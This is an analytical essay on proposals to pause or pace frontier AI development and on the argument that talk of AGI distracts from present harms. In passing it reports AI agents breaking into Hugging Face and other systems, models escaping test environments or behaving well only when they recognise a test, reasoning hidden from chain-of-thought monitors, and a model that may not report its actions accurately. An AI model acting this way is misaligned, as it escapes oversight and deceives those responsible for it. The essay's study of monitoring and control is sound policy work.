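A few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of OpenAI, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, proposed an approach to AI modeled on drug trials. A drug company tries a new medicine on a small group and moves to bigger groups only after it has produced enough evidence of safety, whereas OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public all at once. Under similar rules, an AI developer could continue research and training, but a regulator would decide at each stage whether more people could use the product. The wait would have no fixed length and would end when the evidence was good enough, which would give the developer a reason to produce it.

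The comparison with drug trials is imperfect. A drug stays the same after approval and treats a known illness, while developers keep changing a language model and customers use it for almost anything. Small, short trials would also miss harms that develop slowly, such as Allan Brooks's delusion. And a trial needs someone other than the company to review the results. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 somewhat resembled a drug trial, but OpenAI itself decided when to release each larger version.

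In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute instead asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be voluntary, but outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

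That standard is very demanding, and the institute did not explain what should happen if nobody had met it after six months. The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but no one was responsible for granting one. The threshold was also hard to apply because GPT-4's size and training methods were secret, so a rival could not easily have known whether its next model would be more powerful before training and testing it. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not agree to a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

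In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their dangers was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is fair for research on deception, but some other safety work did not need strong models. Anthropic's own break-ins of 2026 happened in tests that a setup error had left connected to the internet, and laboratories could have agreed in 2023 on how to seal a test environment.

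### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

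The proposed ban on superintelligence fixed one weakness of the 2023 letter, because it would end when conditions were met rather than after a set time. But the signatories didn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support was enough. The ban also applied to something nobody had built yet, so existing products could stay on sale, and a regulator would have to judge before a training run started whether it might produce superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so an American ban worded this way might now appear to cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

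### Company staff ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint request to the US government. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request as companies. The staff wanted Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist later, but they did not call for an immediate stop or slowdown.

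*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories, warns about the automation of AI research, often called recursive self-improvement, in which models do more and more of the work of building their successors. It says this could make models advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. It does not specify the tools for slowing development, but presumably they would include a way to tell from outside what a laboratory is training and a body with the authority to act on that information. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

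Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, expressed the same worry far more harshly when he announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

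Coxon's warning is good evidence of what some staff believe, since he had worked on the central task at both companies and left his career to speak. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because he offered an opinion about the future and no new test results. His former colleagues' statement at least shows that others were worried too, though they asked for a way to slow or stop work later, while he thought the companies were already behaving recklessly.

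### Pausing one company

A few days before Coxon spoke, Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, called on Congress or the White House to shut OpenAI down "at least for a while". He thought OpenAI was untrustworthy, though he did not think AGI was imminent. He had long distrusted Altman, and he read a former employee's essay as asking the public to accept rogue AI as a fact of life. He also objected that OpenAI had apparently known for weeks, without telling anyone, that its agents had taken over a German website.

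His remaining reason was technical. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, known as a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Marcus noted that, according to OpenAI's own data, this made the model somewhat harder to monitor, especially for destructive actions. He thought OpenAI had given up one of the few working safety tools for modest gains in performance.

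He suggested receivership as a model for the pause. In receivership, an outsider takes control of a company, usually one close to bankruptcy, until its main problems are fixed. He would not trust OpenAI again unless someone replaced Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Receivership is attractive because it is an existing legal procedure that lets a business keep operating while someone else makes the decisions. But a receiver normally works to protect creditors or the value of the company, and may not know how to judge a model's chain of thought. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to give a receiver a safety mandate. New leadership is also an odd condition for ending a safety pause, because replacing Altman would not immediately make the models easier to monitor.

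Marcus argues that good cybersecurity practice could probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so he considers it OpenAI's failure and a reason to pause OpenAI. Amodei, by contrast, wants every frontier company to act as if the same thing had happened to it, because similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry. The evidence supports him on that point, since his own company had four such incidents. OpenAI may well be worse than the others, but the evidence does not settle that.

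### Amodei's waiting period

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face agents also frightened him. They had done little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not explain how he arrived at that timeframe.

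He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and a pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting. Altman and Musk agreed with him within hours.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation, while still calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

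- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training
- evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve its successors
- capability thresholds beyond which a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match

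The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. How much it would slow a company depends on how much AI speeds up the company's research. If AI makes research *k* times as fast and the company has to do without it for *T* days after each new model, the company loses *T* × (1 − 1/*k*) days of progress. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If *k* is 2, a company loses at most 30 days from a 60-day wait, and in practice less, since it can still use its previous model. If AI made research ten times as fast, the company could lose up to 54 days from the same wait. The rule would therefore have a mild effect now and a stronger one as self-improvement took hold, as one would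 want.

The wait also limits how many times a year one generation of models can build the next. A 90-day wait allows about four generations and a 60-day wait about six.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, short enough to fit 26 into a year. During that time it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can go on. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei, who considers pausing undesirable, said that no incident prompted the delay in training. Staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

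The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that Anthropic will lose control of its models after six more generations, and multiplies six by 14 to get 84 days of extra life for humanity. His premise is far from established, and he admits that six generations is a guess, but the multiplication makes the size of the offer clear. At 60 to 90 days per generation, the gain would be roughly a year to a year and a half, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

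### Altman and Brockman's thresholds

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. It said that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes both principles in a commentary on the OpenAI post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as an agreement among AI laboratories. Altman and Brockman worried even about well-behaved systems, writing that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*.

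They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, its perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

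Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives a number, whereas most of these proposals define their trigger only in words. It would be a poor trigger on its own, though, because developers keep training a model after it has learned to predict text, and that later training could make it much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. Companies could also change the "evolving" limits to suit themselves. Downes called the whole thing "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, because a company that really had to prove its safeguards before each step could be unable to proceed, depending on who checked the proof.

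The table compares the proposals. Amodei's waiting period and the power to block have separate rows because they would stop different things.

| Proposal | What stops | Who orders it | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Rempel Garner, early 2023 | Wide release | A regulator | No fixed time | Enough evidence of safety at each stage |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | At least six months | Unclear; laboratories were to agree safety protocols |
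| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | No fixed time | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Company staff, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated; the US government would support work on the tools | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marcus, September 2026 | OpenAI's operations | Congress or the White House | "At least for a while" | Solving its core problems; new leadership |
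| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve its successors | A law, with an agency to adjust it | 60 to 90 days at first | Time running out |
| Amodei's power to block, November 2026 | Training or release | The government or licensed testers | No fixed time | Passing the tests, with safety gains to match |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past a capability threshold | Laboratories, by agreement | No fixed time | Demonstrating sufficient safeguards |

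### One release under Amodei's rules

Suppose Congress has passed a law like the one Amodei proposes, and an official has decided that a company is close enough to the frontier for the law to cover it. The company filed a risk assessment before it began training a new model. It finishes training on 1 March and must file another assessment before its staff start using the model.

The agency now has to decide whether the model is significantly more capable than the one before. If so, the waiting period runs to 30 April, or to 30 May if the agency has chosen 90 days. The company's own test scores are the best evidence, but the company has a strong interest in calling the gain small, so the evaluators in its offices would need to run the tests themselves or at least watch.

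Suppose the agency starts the 60-day clock, and an engineer then asks the model to repair a program that filters training data. Amodei lists such filtering among the "mundane and unremarkable" jobs that AI has done at these companies for years, but cleaner data will make the next model more capable. An evaluator who finds the request in the company's logs would have to decide whether the repair breaks the law. There could be thousands of such requests a day, so the evaluators would probably have to trust an automated system to sort them.

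If a licensed tester finds that a model leaves its test environment in three runs out of a thousand, the tester can block the release, but the law has to set the number of escapes that justifies doing so. It also has to specify how much weight to give the other 997 runs, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

If the tester is satisfied, the company could start selling the model on 20 March, with 41 days of the waiting period left. A rival might then buy access and use the model to build its own next one. Amodei's wording, that such a model "cannot be used" to enhance future frontier models, would forbid this too. But the evaluators would have to detect it from the rival's queries, which could look like ordinary programming.

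The threshold rule also requires officials to decide whether the model's safety has improved as much as its abilities, and the two have no common unit. If its score on a hacking test doubles while its escapes from test environments fall by a third, reasonable officials could disagree about whether safety has kept up. Under the Future of Life Institute's letter, no one would have had to make any of these decisions, because the company would not have trained the model. Blunt proposals are easier to administer, but they give up more benefits if the danger turns out to be small.

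### The release that OpenAI halted

OpenAI had already paused a release itself in late September 2026, when it halted the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, including whether the model did only what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported its actions to them. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' responses.

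Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wanted companies to slow deployment while such risks remain, but to continue the research needed to understand them. His research on interacting agents gave him another reason for caution, because a group can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict.

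Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the halt, but he wanted independent oversight of such choices. He warned OpenAI against simply training the model to do better on the tests that had exposed the problem, because that might leave the cause in place. The same risk applies to every proposal that ends a pause when a model passes a test. A company under pressure to launch will work on whatever the test measures, and the improvement may not carry over to anything else.

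Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield disagreed with the whole aim. "Slowing down AI development isn't the point," he said. He thought that the more companies talked about slowing down, the less changed, and he wanted governments to set clear rules with enforceable boundaries. The autumn's events give him some support. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The same management later halted one release, and nobody outside the company had a say in either decision.

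Rules and delay partly overlap. A rule against selling models that fail a safety test would cause the same kind of delay that OpenAI imposed on itself. Newman-Griffis is right that the rule is what matters, because without one, a company can end the delay whenever it likes.

### Checking that anyone has stopped

A pause in training needs some form of inspection because a company can train a model in secret, whereas a release is public. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is the most developed proposal for this. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting them in. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

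METR measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, which an outsider could hardly have done, so such access seems worth having. But banks with resident supervisors have still failed, and a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Inspection abroad is harder still. Amodei concedes that verifying compliance by authoritarian governments would be a serious challenge, and his evaluators would not have access to Chinese laboratories.

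### Rivals and China

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about slowing down. He objected that "whoever wins AI wins" and said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen.

Amodei shares the concern about China, so he rejects a full pause and wants tighter export controls. Parekh reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, or more than a few months ahead of one another. This is a problem for his own plan, because a slowdown that delayed American models by a year or two would use up the entire lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Even Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

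Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against. The disagreement depends largely on what would happen if a laboratory dropped out, and nobody can yet show which side is right about that. If the danger comes mainly from the most careless developer, a careful one that stops achieves little and loses its influence. But it hardly matters who wins if any developer that builds AGI first will lose control of it, and in that case each delay is a gain.

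American companies are also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, resisted a coordinated slowdown. Companies that do agree to one face a legal problem, because a court may see competitors who jointly promise to hold back their products as a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

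A company's lead over its competitors also affects how its proposal to slow down sounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning that competition and was about to sell shares to the public. Whatever Amodei's motives, a general slowdown is easier for a leading company to recommend. Karpf therefore objects to letting companies set their own pace, which they have mostly done so far.

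### Smaller developers and the way out

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked the November plan as "regulatory capture". He argued that assessments, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a company with many small custom models cannot.

Amodei's outline largely meets Sacks's objection, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model for its own accounts department would have no obligations under it. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A law that exempts small developers would not address that danger, and Sacks's objection would apply again to any rule that covered them.

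People on both sides of the argument worry about the lack of a clear way to end a pause. Barez sees momentum for a slowdown, but asks what everyone should do during a pause and how to make the most of it. If the pause has a fixed length, a company can wait until it ends and resume with nothing improved. A waiting period has a milder version of this problem because, unless the agency extends it, it expires on day 60 or 90 even if the evaluators have learned nothing. Requiring a condition such as scientific consensus avoids the problem, but the condition may never be met, and a temporary ban would then become permanent without anyone having voted for that.

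The drug-trial model sets the best terms for a pause. It ties the end of each wait to evidence the developer can collect, and a failed trial stops one product rather than the whole field. Its weakness is that it controls only release, and OpenAI had never released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### What was in force by December 2026

The United States government chose voluntary measures. In early August it set up a security review for advanced models before release, but the review's terms remained unclear, The Times of Israel reported. Brockman said the White House had vetted and approved GPT-6 Astra. Marcus concluded that the reviewers were probably not checking whether anyone could monitor the model's reasoning, though he admitted he had no idea what they did check.

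On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems
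- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a release. The outside audit resembles the independent assessments CAIDP asked for in 2023, but a company that ignores the auditor would answer only to its own board. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", and the text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

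By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen counted "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Eleven weeks is a short time for Congress, so this is weak evidence that it will never pass a law. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already described the mismatch in speed between AI and political institutions, which it compared to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

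Neither the European Commission nor a Florida court is known to have used existing law to restrict a model after the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic controlled its own pauses, and Amodei promised to extend the delay in training if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

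## The argument that AGI draws regulators away from present harms

Some of the earliest critics of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter also wanted governments to regulate AI companies, but they disliked the letter's subject. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They thought it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

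Critics have repeated this argument often since then, usually in a few sentences of an interview or opinion piece. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Regulators, journalists and funders have limited attention and money for AI.
2. Debate about AGI and human extinction takes a share of both.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. The risk from AGI is too small, too uncertain or too distant to justify that loss.

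If all four premises are true, regulators should spend less time on AGI and more on present harms. The last premise is easy to overlook. A fire alarm interrupts a meeting about a leaking roof, but nobody calls it a distraction if the building is on fire. Anyone who calls AGI a distraction has already decided that the risk is small, or at least that it can wait.

### Attention, resources and remedies

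Critics most often argue that AGI takes attention away from present harms. Gebru and colleagues complained that the pause letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a similar complaint in May 2023 about Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI. She told Fast Company that hypothetical war games about AI were easier than real problems, and that they hid the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). In June, Meyer heard her tell a Berlin audience that there was no evidence of AI being "on the brink of malevolent superintelligence" (*The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, 2023). She was worried about bias, disinformation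 and AI that scans people's phones to get around encrypted messaging.

Part of this dispute is about the word "existential". Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that the harms AI already does to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential for them. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing bias in facial recognition, says the "x-risk" she worries about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems.

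Whittaker and Buolamwini have a fair moral point about whose danger counts. But a regulator who accepts it still has to decide how likely extinction is and how much to spend on preventing it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Buolamwini for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without separating them. The paper finds similar imprecision among people who warn of extinction, including Yoshua Bengio.

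Other critics worry more about money and legislative time. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write, "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year," and add that academics and funders have to choose their problems too. The four, three academics and a Google vice-president, compare AGI with an asteroid strike, a known threat to humanity on which people spend relatively little because other problems are more pressing. They would let research on extinction continue and object only to making it a global priority, which they fear would take attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If the attention comes from those problems, AGI may be a real distraction without taking attention from the people AI harms today.

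A focus on AGI might also change which remedies regulators consider. Gebru and colleagues argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people blame the machine, when its builders should be accountable. They want companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also want the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, artists and the workers who filter models' outputs. A regulator worried about a superintelligence escaping might never think to consult these people.

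This version of the argument doesn't depend on regulators having limited resources, because even a regulator with unlimited staff would write the wrong rules if it misunderstood the problem. Several of the replies that weaken the other two versions therefore don't weaken this one.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks of the same scale, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

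The sentence did not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency, so nobody could work out what the priority would require. But it made the distraction argument easier to state. Richards and colleagues responded that making one thing a global priority necessarily takes attention and resources from others.

The next day Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) whether the risk was urgent as well as important. They noted that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that the statement had left out climate change. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing models or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who had signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything to national governments.

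In 2023, whether someone kept building AI was a reasonable test of whether they sincerely thought it was dangerous, but that test no longer works. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and he still works there. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sees good reason to think that people at some of these companies sincerely believe such warnings and have found justifications for continuing their work. So people who keep building AI may still believe it is dangerous, though their sincerity does not show that they are right.

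In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made this argument in an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors, whom Price (2023) quotes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and called them "fearmongering narratives". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors also argued that such warnings encourage countries to race one another and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

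The editors claimed that talk of AGI draws attention away from present harms and that technology companies gain from that talk. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, companies might profit from their own warnings while regulators attended to bias and privacy just as before.

### The argument in September 2026

The argument became prominent again after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Gebru again warned that extinction narratives can distract from present harms and from human accountability, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026).

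Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She set aside whether the executives believed their own warnings, which is a good approach because a sincere warning draws as much attention away from present harms as a cynical one.

Her evidence is weaker. She found it suspicious that the warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But they also came within two months of the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which is a more obvious cause. And if opposition to data centres kept growing through a summer of talk about rogue AI, that talk can't have distracted the public much.

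The science writer Philip Ball (2026) pointed out in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most of the experts' predictions had been wrong, and argued that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In October he complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate. Hinton had just told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter's only reply was "Wow". Ball thinks responses to such claims should mostly address their framing, not the numbers.

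He is right that knowing how to train a model does not make anyone an expert on human extinction, which also depends on biology, war and politics. But a regulator that questions how the issue is framed still has to estimate the risk, because assigning no staff to AGI amounts to an estimate that the risk is close to zero.

Gary Marcus fits neither camp. He thinks talk of extinction has made matters worse, and that nobody has explained well how a machine with both the motive and the intelligence would wipe out humanity. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) adds that humans are too resilient and too widely spread for that. Yet the same essay calls for a public boycott, and five days earlier Marcus had asked the government to pause OpenAI because he was frightened by the company, not by imminent AGI. CAIDP's 2023 complaint had also asked for a halt on grounds that did not require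 AGI. A regulator who dismisses extinction has therefore not answered the case for a pause, which can rest entirely on how a company behaves.

Branko Marcetic takes a milder line in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He accepts that people should worry about rogue agents, but thinks the fixation on superintelligence makes them forget the damage that flawed AI does now. In his best example, which CNN had reported, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off by the time officials found the mistake and called off the operation.

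A chatbot's false statement is a familiar present harm, but this one could have started a war between two nuclear powers. Richards and colleagues anticipated this kind of danger in 2023, when they wrote that AI is more likely to cause mass death through stupidity than through superintelligence. The example supports Marcetic's claim that current AI is dangerous enough. But a rule that analysts must check a chatbot's claims would reduce both an everyday harm and a catastrophic risk, so the example doesn't support neatly dividing regulators' time between the two.

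Not everyone on the left agrees that the alarm is a distraction. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) defends Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced plans the same month for a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict new safety regime. Many of Phillips's allies dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies.

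### Whether present harms have to lose

Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If AGI then takes up 20 per cent of the committee's AI time and the total stays the same, present harms get 80 hours. To keep spending 100 hours on present harms, the committee would have to increase its total by 25 per cent, to 125 hours, because 80 per cent of 125 is 100.

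If AGI takes a share *s* of attention, total attention has to grow to 1/(1 − *s*) times its previous level for present harms to get as much as before. A share of 10 per cent requires growth of about 11 per cent, while a share of 50 per cent requires total attention to double. The distraction argument is therefore much stronger if AGI dominates the debate than if it is a small part of it.

Some AGI hours, such as those spent on a hearing on independent testing, may also help with present harms. If half of them do, the committee needs to increase its total hours by only 11 per cent instead of 25.

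In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that fear of catastrophe can win support for broad AI rules from people who don't normally care about discrimination or privacy, and that a political culture alert to one AI risk will be more open to others. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. A legislator who finds talk of extinction ridiculous may instead come to distrust everyone who wants to regulate AI. As Meyer noted, the investor Marc Andreessen called the extinction warnings unscientific in 2023. He agreed with Whittaker on that but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI should be built as fast as possible.

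Swoboda and colleagues test the argument in more detail. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an institutional stake in the answer. They examine four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who write laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

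Their doubts about causes are often persuasive. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the risks, so executives can be heard without warning of extinction.

On legislation, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The example is out of date because SB 53 now covers those risks, but this means California has legislated on both subjects, which fits their view better than the critics'. Newsom justified the veto partly by saying that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, so he used a form of the distraction argument to stop a regulation.

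Swoboda and colleagues' strongest reply to the argument is that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but their own point about ChatGPT counts against this reply. Suppose the committee's time rose from 100 hours to 125 only because millions of people started using chatbots. If nobody had discussed AGI, present harms could have had all 125 hours. If AGI takes up 25 of them, present harms get the same 100 hours as before, which is 25 fewer than they could have had. To show that AGI took no attention away from present harms, someone would have to know how much attention they would have received if nobody had discussed AGI. Researchers can answer a small part of that question with survey experiments that show people different messages.

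The premise that resources are limited holds best inside regulators and is weakest for public debate, where critics most often apply it. A newspaper can double its coverage of AI within a week, but an agency needs much longer to double its expert staff, and a parliament has a fixed number of days in session. At the European Commission's small AI Office, an expert who spends a month on a model's ability to escape a test can't spend that month on its biases.

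### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Price wrote his essay because he thought that *Nature*'s editors had broken a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure is, the more certain people have to be that it won't happen before they ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather would damage the rubber seals on its rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests that the risk from a technology that could kill everyone should be no higher than the risk on a commercial flight, roughly one serious accident in 10 million.

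It follows that anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction has to be almost certain, while anyone who takes it seriously has to show only that it is not extremely unlikely. Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be that certain. He is defending his former field, since he used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the rule is standard in medicine and aviation.

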